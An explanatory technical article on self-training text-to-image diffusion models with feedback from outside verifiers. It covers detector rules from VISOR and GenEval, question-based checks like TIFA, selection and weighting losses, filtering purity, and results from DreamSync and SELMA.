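# Training image generators on their own filtered outputs with feedback from an outside detector

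## The loop and the ideas it rests on

A text-to-image generator is a model that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. These generators draw convincing dogs and cars, but they often put the dog on the wrong side of the car, or draw five cups when the prompt specifies seven. One way to reduce these mistakes is to have the generator draw many pictures, use an outside program to compare each picture with its prompt, and train the generator again on the result. The outside program, called the verifier, may be an object detector, which finds named objects in an image and draws a box around each, a text reader, or a model that answers questions about images. Its output for one image and prompt, called the verdict, is either a pass or fail or a score. Developers usually run the procedure several times, and each run is called a round.

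### One round, step by step

For the prompt "a dog to the left of a car", the generator might draw 100 images, of which 20 are correct. These numbers are invented but realistic. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2023) tested Stable Diffusion 2, an open generator from 2022, on prompts of this kind, and the model got both the objects and their positions right in 18.75% of its images.

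The first step is sampling. Each of the 100 images starts from different random noise, so the images differ, and some fit the prompt by luck. In the second step, a detector looks for a dog and a car in each image, and a short rule compares the positions of the two boxes. We assume for now that the verifier makes no errors, so 20 images pass and 80 fail.

In the third step, the verdict determines what the generator will train on. Filtering keeps the 20 good images with their prompt and discards the other 80. Relabelling also keeps the failures but changes their text, so a picture with the dog on the wrong side becomes a correct example of "a dog to the right of a car". Chen and colleagues built Iterative Prompt Relabeling on this idea. Other methods give each image a weight or use the verdict as a reward.

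The fourth step is to train the generator on the resulting image-text pairs. The loop then repeats with the updated generator, which may now get 30 images out of 100 right and so supply more good examples. The training set can be small. In *Generating on Generated*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) generated images for 5,000 prompts in each round and kept only 300 of them for training, chosen by automatic scores for prompt match, aesthetic quality and human preference.

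Each of these steps was first used outside image generation. Self-training is an old technique for classifiers. A model trained on a few labelled examples predicts labels for unlabelled ones, then trains on its own confident predictions, called pseudo-labels. The model itself selects which labels to train on. Filtering resembles rejection sampling, a statistical method for drawing from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. The method draws from an easier distribution and discards some draws by a fixed rule, so that the remaining draws follow the desired distribution. Relabelling comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. When a robot arm misses its target, hindsight relabelling stores the attempt as a success at reaching the point where the arm ended up. Chen and colleagues name Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, which applies the same idea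 to written instructions, as a forerunner, and claim to be the first to use prompt relabelling with diffusion models.

### Why train on generated images at all

Training on more real photographs with correct captions is the obvious alternative, but such captions are scarce for spatial relations and counts. In *Improving Explicit Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation through an Automatically Derived Dataset*, Salaberria, Azkune and colleagues (2024) found explicit spatial words in only 0.72% of the captions in LAION-2B, a web collection on which Stable Diffusion trained. "Left" and "right" made up 64.1% of those relations, but they were of little use because the training procedure mirrors images at random without changing their captions. If a picture of a dog to the left of a car is mirrored, the dog appears on the right, but the caption still places it on the left.

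Captions written by human annotators, like web text, contain few spatial words. Chatterjee, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues (2024), in *Getting it Right*, counted spatial words in COCO, a collection of photographs with such captions, and found "left" in 0.16% of captions and "below" in 0.15%. People describing a photograph presumably see no need to say where things are.

Correct counts become scarce even faster as the number rises. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, a 2023 paper on image-text models, describes a filter that keeps a web image only if its caption contains a number word and a detector finds that number of objects of one kind. It reports that the filter kept more than 158,000 images for "two" and about 100 for "ten" from the 400 million pairs in LAION-400M. Above six objects, captions tend to use "a group of" or "many" instead of a number.

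Better captions on real images help. Chatterjee and colleagues had a model write spatial captions for about six million existing images. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on fewer than 15,000 images, each with an ordinary and a spatial caption, and raised its score on a standard spatial test from 0.1507 to 0.1840. Fine-tuning on only 444 images, all with more than 18 objects, gave 0.2133. The same number of images with fewer than six objects gave 0.1309, below the original score, so the choice of images mattered as well as the wording. Human annotators judged only 66.57% of the sampled sentences from the machine-written captions correct.

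The shortage of spatial examples is probably not the whole explanation. *Why Settle for Mid* (2025) attributes the problem both to this shortage and to the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers but represents relations poorly. *Everything in Its Place* (2026) likewise finds that generators with stronger text encoders do better on spatial prompts. It reports that even the best generators score only about 60 out of 100, with spatial reasoning as their main weakness. If the encoder gives almost the same numbers for "left of" and "right of", training the rest of the generator on more examples will have limited benefit.

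The loop is attractive because it lets a developer make training examples for exactly the prompts on which the generator fails. This requires no photographer or annotator, only a verifier that can recognise a successful image. Recognising a successful image is usually much easier than generating one. A detector can check the picture of the dog and the car by finding the two objects and comparing their positions, whereas the generator has to make every part of the picture consistent.

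Checking an image is easier than drawing it when there are few objects, but that advantage shrinks as the number grows. Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems in *NumBench* on prompts that ask for up to 100 objects. On prompts with one kind of object, no commercial system they display reached 0.75 out of 1 for counts up to 25, and none exceeded 0.16 for counts from 76 to 100. They collected some of these images in early 2025, so the newest systems may do better. The measurements also become doubtful at high counts. Agreement among three human counters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.82 for counts up to 25 to 0.33 for counts above 75, and the correlation between detectors and people fell from above 0.80 to about 0.40. Replacing their group of three detectors with any single one shifted the overall score by at least 0.10.

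### How a diffusion model learns and draws

Most of the generators in these experiments are diffusion models, which learn to draw by learning to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the training procedure its usual form. Take an image x₀, choose a noise level t at random, mix the image with random noise ε, and ask the network to predict the noise. With the prompt c as a further input, the noisy image z and the denoising loss L are

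$$z=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon+\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0,\qquad L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2\,\big]$$

θ stands for the network's weights, ε_θ is the network's noise prediction, and ᾱ_t is the share of the image that remains at noise level t, close to 1 at the lowest level and close to 0 at the highest. The loss is the average squared difference between the true and predicted noise.

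The formula has no term for objects or positions, so the network learns from the prompt only because the prompt helps it predict the noise. If the words "to the left of a car" reliably go with a dog in the left half of the image, a network that uses them will predict the noise in that half better. This explains why wrong or missing captions do so much damage and how filtering works. In the loop, x₀ is one of the generator's own images and c is its prompt. The formula stays the same, and the verifier only selects which pairs go into it.

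Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced the computation the procedure needs by running it on a compressed version of the image, which a second network turns back into pixels. They also added the mechanism that feeds the text into the denoising network. Stable Diffusion is based on this design. Flow models, a newer family, learn a path from noise to image with a related loss, and the loop works in much the same way for them.

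To draw a picture, the generator starts from pure noise. At each step the network predicts the noise in the current image, the sampler removes part of it, and in the original procedure it adds back a little fresh noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. The prompt enters at every step, and most generators amplify its effect by a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, the procedure sometimes leaves the prompt out, so that the same network learns to predict noise with and without it. During sampling, the generator uses the combination

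$$(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z)$$

where z is the noisy image and w sets the strength. A higher w pushes the picture away from what the network would draw without a prompt and towards what is typical of this prompt. The price is variety: the individual images get clearer, and they look more alike. A loop that samples with strong guidance therefore trains on images that were already less varied before the verifier saw any of them.

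### Changing all the weights or a few

Full fine-tuning lets every weight of the generator change in each round. The common cheaper choice is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed for language models. They freeze a weight matrix W₀ of size d × k and train an addition to it:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

B has size d × r and A has size r × k, with r far smaller than d and k. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with r = 4, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three.

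An adapter suits a loop with several rounds, because the developer can store it as a small file and subtract it to recover the original generator. It also limits the kinds of change that training can make, but a low-rank change can still be large, so the generator may still end up far from the original. Chen and colleagues ran their loop on Stable Diffusion 2 with and without the adapter, and on the larger Stable Diffusion XL only with it.

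### Measuring how far the generator has moved

For each prompt, a generator defines a probability distribution over images: it draws some images often and others almost never. Retraining replaces this distribution with a new one. The usual measure of how far a distribution P has moved from a distribution Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

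The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the dog-and-car example, let Q be the original generator and P a generator that has learned the filtered images perfectly. P produces every correct image five times as often as Q did and never produces an incorrect one. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore 5 for every image P produces, and the divergence is log 5, or about 1.61 with natural logarithms. If training only raises the share of correct images from 20% to 30% and leaves the mix within each group unchanged, the divergence is about 0.03.

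The order of the two distributions matters. If P and Q are exchanged, the divergence in the perfect case is infinite, because the original generator produces images that the new one never would. The divergence also measures only how far a generator is from the original, so one that has learned to put the dog on the left and one that can no longer draw dogs may have the same divergence.

### Where new information enters

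A loop in which a model trains on its own output looks as if it promises something for nothing. Without the verifier it would. Suppose that the generator trains on all 100 images, each with the caption "a dog to the left of a car". The correct ones make up a fifth of the training set, which is the rate at which the generator already draws them. With unlimited samples, the distribution that fits the data best is the one the generator already has. In symbols,

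$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\right]=0$$

which means that, on average, no small change of the weights would make the generator's own images more probable. With only 100 samples the fit does shift, since a batch may by chance contain 16 correct images or 24, but it shifts in a random direction. The images are a product of the weights, the prompt and random numbers, and none of these holds any knowledge about "left" that the generator lacked before.

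The argument assumes plain sampling. With guidance, the images come from a sharper distribution than the one the network learned, so training on them does change the generator. This may even raise its score, but only by making permanent an effect that guidance could already produce with the same weights. In practice, training on unselected images tends to make the generator worse. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on random selections of its own images, its output gradually lost fine detail.

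The verifier gives the generator information from outside its own outputs. A detector has learned from photographs in which people marked and named the objects, and its verdicts pass some of that knowledge to the generator. Each pass-or-fail verdict conveys only a little information, at most 0.72 bits if one image in five passes. The 100 verdicts in the example therefore convey at most 72 bits, and fewer if the verifier makes mistakes. The names and positions of the boxes convey more, which is one reason to relabel failed images instead of discarding them. With either kind of feedback, the generator can learn only the distinctions that the verifier makes. For example, a rule that checks only the names and positions of boxes will pass an image of a five-legged dog if the dog is to the left of the car.

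Some newer methods use more feedback from the verifier than a pass-or-fail verdict. In *UniEvo-VL* (2026), a vision-language model critiques each image for its fidelity to the prompt, its lettering and its visual quality. A second model uses the critique to revise the prompt, and the generator produces a new image. The critic checks this image against the original prompt, but its verdict only determines whether the example enters training. The generator then learns from the revised prompt. Both outside models stay fixed, so the outside knowledge available to the loop does not grow from round to round.

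Outside information can also enter the loop through prompts. Zhang and colleagues started from 172,000 prompts that users had shared on the website Lexica together with pictures they liked, and selected 40,000 of them for clarity, detail and variety. These prompts contain information about what people want to see, and a developer can add prompts about left and right to target a known weakness. However, a prompt alone provides no way to distinguish a good image from a bad one. Developers can also add real images with reliable captions to the training set in each round, and only these give the generator direct examples of what actual dogs and cars look like.

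Repeating the loop accumulates gains, but it can also do harm in three ways. Repeated filtering can reduce variety until the generator draws nearly the same dog and the same car every time. Training can exploit the verifier's mistakes, so that the verdicts improve while the images do not, which is known as reward hacking. Small sampling and fitting errors can also accumulate over rounds, in the worst case causing model collapse, a progressive loss of quality or variety.

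## How a verifier checks an image

The dog-and-car example assumed a verifier that makes no errors. Real verifiers pass some wrong images and fail some correct ones, and the two error rates determine how many wrong images end up in the training set. The errors depend on how the verifier judges an image from its pixels.

### From pixels to a verdict

A detector takes an image and returns a list of detections, each with an object name, the edges of a box and a confidence between 0 and 1 that is usually higher for clearer objects. For a picture 512 pixels wide, the list might contain a car with confidence 0.97 between pixels 180 and 480, a dog with 0.94 between pixels 100 and 200, and a second dog with 0.15 in the shadow under the car. The program drops every box below a threshold, say 0.3, which removes the second dog. It checks that the remaining objects match the prompt and then compares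 the centres of their boxes. The dog's centre is at pixel 150 and the car's is at pixel 330, so the dog is to the left, as the prompt requires, and the image passes. For "above" and "below", the program compares vertical positions.

Verifiers differ in how they treat extra objects. Chen and colleagues used the detector GLIPv2 and failed any image in which the number of objects differed from the prompt. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) checks the number only when the prompt specifies one, so an image of three books and two laptops counts as correct for the prompt "a book and a laptop".

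The threshold has to suit the detector, because a confidence of 0.4 from one detector may mean something different from 0.4 from another. Published verifiers use values from 0.1 to 0.9. Lowering the threshold admits more false detections but misses fewer real objects. In GenEval, the default of 0.3 worked for most prompts, but images with several objects of one kind produced too many low-confidence boxes. Ghosh and colleagues therefore raised the threshold to 0.9 for counting, which increased agreement with human annotators from 0.37 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

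Raising a detector's threshold can make a verifier less strict. If a picture shows six cups and one is half hidden, a detector with a high threshold may miss that cup, and the picture then passes as "five cups". The best setting is therefore hard to guess. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tuned a detector's two thresholds on 240 images that people had labelled. The choice also affects training. Chen and colleagues' loop gained less with a threshold of 0.60 than with 0.45.

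### The rules of VISOR and GenEval

Chen and colleagues took their prompts from VISOR, a test of left, right, above and below that Gokhale, Palangi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Benchmarking Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation*. VISOR pairs 80 kinds of everyday object in all 3,160 possible ways. Each pair has eight prompts, which cover the four relations with the objects in either order, for a total of 25,280. The generator draws four images per prompt. OWL-ViT, a detector that can search for any object name, draws boxes around the objects it finds with a confidence threshold of 0.1, and a rule compares the centres of the boxes.

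The test's object accuracy is the share of images in which the detector finds both objects. The VISOR score is the share in which it finds both and their positions are right. The conditional score is the VISOR score divided by object accuracy, so it measures how often the positions are right when the detector finds both objects. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's generator from 2022, had an object accuracy of 63.93% and a VISOR score of 37.89%, so its conditional score was 59.27%. Another score is the share of prompts for which all four images are correct, which was 7.49% for DALL-E 2.

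All eight systems in the study had conditional scores between 59% and 66%. A generator that placed the two objects at random would score about 50%, so these systems made little use of the words "left" and "above". Their VISOR scores differed widely, mostly because some systems drew both objects more often than others. Many of the images that pass such a check are right by luck. This does no harm in training, since a picture with the dog on the left is a correct example even if the generator put it there by chance.

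VISOR compares the centres without any margin, so a difference of a single pixel is enough. This causes trouble when a generator merges two objects, for example by painting an animal onto the side of a bicycle. Human annotators found merged objects in 32.46% of the DALL-E 2 images they saw. GenEval therefore requires a minimum distance. If A and B have box centres x_A and x_B and widths w_A and w_B, then B counts as being to the right of A only if

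$$x_B > x_A + c\,(w_A+w_B), \qquad c=0.1$$

The vertical rule uses heights instead of widths. Ghosh and colleagues chose the value of c that agreed best with people.

Suppose a dog is looking out of a car window. The dog's box is 60 pixels wide and centred at 310, and the car's is 300 pixels wide and centred at 330. VISOR accepts this as a dog to the left of a car. GenEval fails the image because the centres are only 20 pixels apart and it requires 36. If the dog moves to the next window, with its centre at 290, the image passes both tests, although few people would describe it as a dog to the left of a car. When two boxes just touch side by side, their centres are five times as far apart as GenEval requires.

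*Why Settle for Mid* argues that comparing centres is often inaccurate in complex scenes. Centres also don't show which way an object faces or which object is nearer to the viewer. *SpatialReward* (2026) introduces a test that covers orientation, depth, more complex arrangements, and the position and number of pieces of text. It reports that Qwen-Image, a recent generator, averages 0.87 on the usual checks of objects, counts, colours and positions but only 0.23 on the new test. A loop that uses only the usual checks would have little left to correct in such a generator, even if the generator handled depth or orientation badly.

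Each of GenEval's 553 short prompts specifies one object, two objects, a count from two to four, a colour, a position, or two objects with a different colour each. The detector, Mask2Former, was trained on COCO, a dataset in which people have marked objects of 80 kinds. It returns a box and an outline for each object. For a prompt such as "a photo of a red bicycle", the program crops the image to the bicycle's box and paints everything outside the outline grey. It then passes the result to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. CLIP compares the cropped image with phrases for ten colours, and the program takes the best match as the bicycle's colour. Without the cropping and the grey background, other objects in the picture interfere with CLIP's scores. On prompts with two coloured objects, these steps raised agreement with human annotators from a kappa of 0.01 to 0.49.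 An image passes only if every element of the prompt is correct.

Ghosh and colleagues compared these verdicts with five human annotations for each of 1,200 images. GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, compared with 88% agreement among the annotators themselves. For positions, it agreed with them slightly more often than they agreed with one another (82% against 80%). The images came from 2023 generators, and GenEval's agreement with people has declined as generators have improved.

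A verifier can agree with people on most images and still be useless. On prompts for a single object, GenEval agreed with people on 95% of the images, but its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about zero. Almost every image was correct, so a program that passed everything would have agreed with people just as often. In the dog-and-car example, a program that failed every image would be right 80% of the time but would leave nothing to train on. A developer therefore needs to know both the share of correct images that pass and the share of wrong images that pass.

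### Questions and text reading

Detector rules suit short prompts with a fixed form. They cannot check "a scarecrow made of ice" or "lit by the setting sun". For such prompts, a developer can ask a vision-language model questions about the image. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a standard procedure. A language model, GPT-3, splits the prompt into elements and writes questions with expected answers for each one. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the procedure drops every question where its answer differs from the expected one. The vision-language model then answers the remaining questions from the image, and the score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones.

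For the prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", the procedure kept ten questions. An image from Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed a dry dog that was not standing, and it scored 7 out of 10. It lost three points for two faults because two of the questions were about whether the dog was wet. The weight of a requirement depends on how many questions the language model writes about it. DSG, a later benchmark of the same type, requires its questions to be distinct.

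When Hu and colleagues had people check 1,000 of the questions, only 7 were unreasonable. The answers are less reliable because vision-language models miscount and misjudge positions too. Over many images, the TIFA score had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect. CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to compare the whole prompt with the whole image, reached 0.33. CLIPScore is especially weak on positions. When Gokhale and colleagues reversed the relation in each prompt, for example from "left" to "right", the average score changed by less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

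*DreamSync* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2025) built this kind of verifier into a training loop. A language model wrote 28,250 prompts and about ten questions for each. The generator made eight images per prompt, and the vision-language model BLIP-2 answered the questions about each image. None of the questions concerned beauty, so a second model scored each image's aesthetic quality, and an image had to pass both checks. In the first round, more than a quarter of the prompts produced at least one image that passed both.

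For words inside an image, such as the lettering on a shop sign, the natural verifier is a text reader. It returns the characters it finds, and a rule compares them with the words in the prompt. If a sign shows "OPEM" instead of "OPEN", the rule can fail the image or score it 0.75 for getting three of the four letters right. Bhatnagar studied a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 that had been trained with the text reader PaddleOCR as its reward. He evaluated it with a vision-language model that read the lettering without being given the intended words. This was a sensible precaution, because a model that is given the words may accept a smeared version of them.

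A blurred or irrelevant picture can still contain a readable sign, so text readers are often used with other checks. *DataEvolver* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a system that collects and generates training images, combined a text reader with checks of image quality and fit to the topic. Its verifier also recorded why it rejected each image, which a plain pass or fail would not show. When many of the rejected images were duplicates, the system varied its search queries, and duplicates in the next round fell from 278 to 148.

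### Pass or fail, or partial credit

With partial credit, the score is the share of the prompt's requirements that an image meets. If a prompt has n questions and F_j is 1 when answer j is right and 0 otherwise, the partial and strict scores are

$$S_{\text{partial}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}F_j,\qquad S_{\text{strict}}=\prod_{j=1}^{n}F_j$$

The strict score is 1 if every answer is right and 0 otherwise. If the score is instead the fraction of requirements met, an image with a dog on the wrong side of a car scores 0.67 because it meets two of the three requirements, and an image with only a car scores 0.33.

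Partial credit helps most when every image fails the strict check. Many training methods compare the images generated for one prompt, and a group with equal scores provides no preference among them (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026, *SPROUT*). If all eight images of the dog and the car fail, they get the same strict score, and such a method can't learn from them. With partial credit, the images that contain both objects still score higher than those that don't.

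With partial credit, however, easy requirements can dominate the score. A generator that always draws both objects but places them at random earns 0.83 on average, and most of that score doesn't depend on their positions. A generator trained on partial credit may therefore get better at what it already does fairly well without improving on the hard part of the prompt.

The strict score is also sensitive to the verifier's mistakes. If a vision-language model answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect image passes all ten of ten questions only 60% of the time, but passes at least nine 91% of the time. This may be why Sun and colleagues used the partial score with a pass mark of 0.9, which by their formula allows one wrong answer in ten. For prompts with fewer than ten questions, one wrong answer brings the score below 0.9, so the image must pass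 every question, as under the strict score.

### Detectors and learned reward models

The main alternative to these verifiers is a learned reward model, which predicts how much people would like an image for a given prompt. ImageReward, a well-known example, was trained on 137,000 comparisons by expert annotators. It combines fit to the prompt, beauty and realism into a single score, so a developer cannot tell from a low score which of these is at fault. A detector instead returns a list of objects that the developer can inspect.

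With a general-purpose detector, the developer doesn't have to collect these comparisons. Either kind of model is also far cheaper than having people check every image. Ghosh and colleagues paid $3,600 for 6,000 annotations, or 60 cents each. At that rate, one annotation for each of the 226,000 images in a round of DreamSync would cost about $136,000.

Detectors and reward models gave similar gains when Chen and colleagues tried both on Stable Diffusion 2. Without relabelling, training with the detector's verdicts raised spatial accuracy from 18.75% to 21.50%, and training with ImageReward raised it to 22.25%. With a low-rank adapter, the results were 22.00% and 24.00%. The same detector measured the accuracy, which should have favoured the detector-trained versions if it favoured either. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of feedback came with different training methods. The percentages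 are also all multiples of 0.25, which suggests a test of 400 images, few enough that a gap of one or two points can be due to chance.

A detector cannot replace a reward model where image quality matters. As Ghosh and colleagues point out, GenEval can check how many people are in an image but not how many fingers each of them has. Its rules do not cover style, lighting or realism either. This is presumably why developers often add an aesthetic score, as Sun and colleagues did.

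The rules about boxes are exact, but the detector that supplies the boxes, Mask2Former, makes errors. It was trained on photographs, so it does worse on clip art. It sometimes merges overlapping objects of the same kind into one box. If an object has a hole, the outline may include the hole, and CLIP then classifies the colour of the background.

Newer models also have limits. Bhatnagar used the detector OWLv2 and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. Before relying on them, he tested both on real photographs of 58 everyday objects outside the COCO list and dropped six that at least one model missed in more than a fifth of the photographs. On generated images, both models counted accurately up to five but not at six or seven. They also erred in opposite directions when he compared two generators, which suggests that some errors are systematic.

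### How many of the kept images are correct

The two error rates determine how clean the training set is. Suppose that 20 of 100 images are correct and that the verifier passes 90% of the correct images and 10% of the wrong ones. It keeps 18 correct images and 8 wrong ones, so 18 of the 26 kept images, or 69%, are correct. In general, if p is the share of correct images before the check, t the share of correct images that pass and f the share of wrong images that pass, the share of correct images among those kept is

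$$\text{purity}=\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}$$

For a harder prompt, only 2% of the images may be correct. Out of 1,000 images, the same verifier keeps 18 of the 20 correct ones and 98 of the 980 wrong ones. Only 16% of the kept images are now correct, because even a tenth of the wrong images outnumbers all the correct ones. To reach a purity of 90% while still passing 90% of the correct images, the verifier could pass only about one in 500 of the wrong images.

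A developer can raise the purity by setting a stricter pass mark or requiring two verifiers to agree. The table compares both options with the original verifier. The error rates are invented, and the last row assumes the two verifiers make mistakes independently.

| Check | Correct images that pass | Wrong images that pass | Purity if 20% are correct | Purity if 2% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
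| One verifier | 90% | 10% | 69% | 16% |
| Stricter pass mark | 60% | 2% | 88% | 38% |
| Two verifiers, both must pass | 81% | 1% | 95% | 62% |

The stricter threshold rejects a third of the correct images that the original verifier would have kept, so the developer has to generate 1,500 images instead of 1,000 to keep the same number of correct ones. Because a detector is most confident about large, complete objects in plain view, the stricter threshold also tends to remove dogs that are small, half hidden or drawn in an unusual style, even when they are in the right place.

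Using two verifiers looks better in the table, but the real gain is smaller if both models learned from similar photographs, because they will often fail on the same images. Bhatnagar still required images to pass both models in his main test. He had 50 of the images that passed checked by hand, and all 50 were correct.

Rates as low as 2% do occur. On GenEval's position prompts, Stable Diffusion 2.1 passed 7% of the time and version 1.4 only 1%. These low scores also show that the verifier rarely passed wrong images on those prompts. If it had passed 10% of them, even a generator that never succeeded would have scored about 10%. Most of the wrong images probably lacked one of the two objects, which is easy to detect. As the generator learns to draw both objects, more of its remaining mistakes will be borderline cases such as the dog in the car window, and the verifier may pass a larger share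 of wrong images than it did in the first round.

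## Selecting and weighting images by the verdict

Of the 100 images of the dog and the car, 20 passed the check and 80 failed. The developer can leave out the failures, keep them with less weight, or pair them with passing images and train on the difference.

### Three losses for the same 100 images

Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the denoising loss on image i, averaged over noise levels. Rejection sampling trains only on the set K of images that passed:

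$$L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i\in K}\ell_i(\theta)$$

In the example, K has 20 images, and the 80 failures have no effect on training. A generator that learned the kept images perfectly would draw from the distribution

$$q(x\mid c)=\frac{p(x\mid c)\,v(x,c)}{P(\text{pass}\mid c)}$$

where p is the original generator and v is 1 for an image that passes and 0 otherwise. Correct images become five times as likely, as before, but their proportions stay the same, so if a tenth of them show a sitting dog, a tenth still do after training.

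Best-of-N draws N images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. It keeps an image even if all N are wrong, so developers usually add a minimum score. Best-of-N also keeps easy prompts from dominating the training set. If 95 of 100 images for the prompt "a photo of a dog" pass, rejection sampling takes almost five times as many examples from that prompt as from the dog-and-car prompt, while best-of-N takes one from each.

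Reward-weighted regression trains on all 100 images but multiplies each loss by an exponential of the image's score rᵢ:

$$L_{\text{weight}}(\theta)=\frac{\sum_i e^{\beta r_i}\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i e^{\beta r_i}}$$

With β = 0, all images count equally, and with a very large β, only the top-scoring ones matter. Suppose β is 5 and the score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A correct image then has a weight of 148 and a wrong one a weight of 1, so the 80 failures make up 2.6% of the total weight. With these settings, weighting is almost the same as rejection sampling. The two methods differ more when the scores are graded, because an image that scores 0.5 has a weight of only 12.

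Neither loss pushes the generator away from a failed image. Failures become rarer only because the probabilities have to add up to one. Preference optimisation does push, by training on pairs of a passing image w and a failing image l for the same prompt. For diffusion models, the usual version compares the generator with a frozen copy of itself from before training, whose denoising loss is ℓ^ref:

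$$L_{\text{pair}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\Big(\kappa\big[(\ell^{\text{ref}}_w-\ell_w)-(\ell^{\text{ref}}_l-\ell_l)\big]\Big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and κ sets how strongly the loss responds to a difference. The first inner bracket measures how much better the generator has become at denoising the passing image, and the second measures the same for the failing one. The loss falls as the first increases relative to the second.

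The 20 passes and 80 failures can form 1,600 pairs. If the developer uses each image at most once, there are only 20 pairs, and 60 failures go unused. The two images in most pairs differ in much more than the position of the dog. The passing image may show a brown dog in sunshine and the failing one a white dog in the rain, and nothing in that pair marks position as the relevant difference. The accidental differences average out only over many pairs. The loss can also fall while the generator gets worse at both images, as long as it gets worse at the failing one faster.

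### DreamSync

DreamSync, the loop that Sun and colleagues built, generated eight images for each prompt and kept at most one. To qualify, an image had to meet the 0.9 pass mark for fidelity to the prompt and score at least 0.6 out of 1 on the aesthetic model, VILA. DreamSync then kept the qualifying image with the highest aesthetic score.

The researchers trained a low-rank adapter on the selected images with the ordinary denoising loss. For Stable Diffusion XL, they list 10,000 prompts per round, 2,000 to 3,000 selected images and about four hours of fine-tuning on four graphics cards. The share of prompts with at least one qualifying image rose from 26.55% in the first round to 29.77% in the second and 30.90% in the third. They stopped there because the gains were shrinking.

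After three rounds, the share of correct answers on the TIFA benchmark rose from 83.5% to 85.2%, and the share of images with every answer correct rose from 45.5% to 49.2%. The average aesthetic score rose from 60.9 to 64.3 out of 100. Since BLIP-2 had both selected the training images and graded this test, some of the gain could have come from BLIP-2's errors. Sun and colleagues therefore graded TIFA again with a different model, PaLI, and the score still rose, from 90.09% to 92.02%. PaLI also graded the DSG benchmark, whose prompts are unlike the training prompts, and that score rose from 83.4% to 86.3%.

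The older Stable Diffusion 1.4 gained less. So few of its images qualified that Sun and colleagues lowered the minimum scores to 0.85 and 0.5. Its TIFA score rose from 76.6% to 77.6%, and its aesthetic score hardly changed (44.6 to 44.9).

The main human evaluation used 1,060 images per generator. Each image had three raters, who answered about eight questions about it. Accuracy rose from 70.9% to 74.3%. The 18.5% improvement in lettering that the abstract highlights is relative, a rise from 27% to 32%. In a smaller study, three members of the team compared 200 pairs of images side by side and chose the image in each pair that fitted the prompt better. The result was a tie, 50.08% to 49.92%, and all three agreed on only 42.5% of the pairs. The two studies are compatible, because a gain of 3.4 points over eight questions is about one more correct detail in every four images, which is easy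 to miss in a side-by-side comparison.

One DreamSync experiment separates the effect of the verdict from the effect of extra training. After a single round in which both models selected the images, the TIFA score rose from 83.5% to 84.7%. It reached 84.8% with only the question-answering model and 83.8% with only the aesthetic model. Because the aesthetic-only version also trained on the generator's own images but gained just 0.3 points, most of DreamSync's gain in fidelity seems to come from checking the images against their prompts.

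### A gain without any verdict

*SELMA* (Li, Cho and colleagues, 2024) trained generators on their own images, keeping every image without checking it. The language model GPT-3.5 wrote 5,000 prompts, 1,000 in each of five styles: everyday scenes, long descriptions, counts, requests like those of real users, and scenes that defy common sense. The generator drew one image per prompt. *SELMA* then trained a separate adapter on each style and averaged the five.

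The results matched or exceeded DreamSync's. Stable Diffusion XL reached 85.6% on TIFA, compared with 85.2% for DreamSync, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 reached 79.5%, compared with 77.6%. Annotators compared images for 200 prompts and, when they had a preference, chose the trained version of Stable Diffusion XL 67.9% of the time.

This looks like a counterexample to the argument that a generator gains nothing from its own unselected output, but that argument assumes plain sampling. Li and colleagues sampled with a guidance strength of 7.5. The choice of prompts also steers training towards particular skills. Averaging the adapters helped too. On Stable Diffusion 2, the average of five scored 77.7% on DSG, while a single adapter trained on all the images scored 74.4% and the original generator 70.3%. (A different model graded these answers, so the figures are not comparable with DreamSync's on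 the same benchmark.)

Two further results suggest that image quality was not decisive. The same procedure gave 76.8% with real images and their original captions, slightly less than with generated images. Stable Diffusion XL scored 81.3% on DSG after training on images from the weaker Stable Diffusion 2, but 80.2% after training on its own images. Part of the benefit may come from fine-tuning on clear, well-matched prompts of any origin. Testing the original generator at a higher guidance strength would show how much of the benefit could come from guidance alone.

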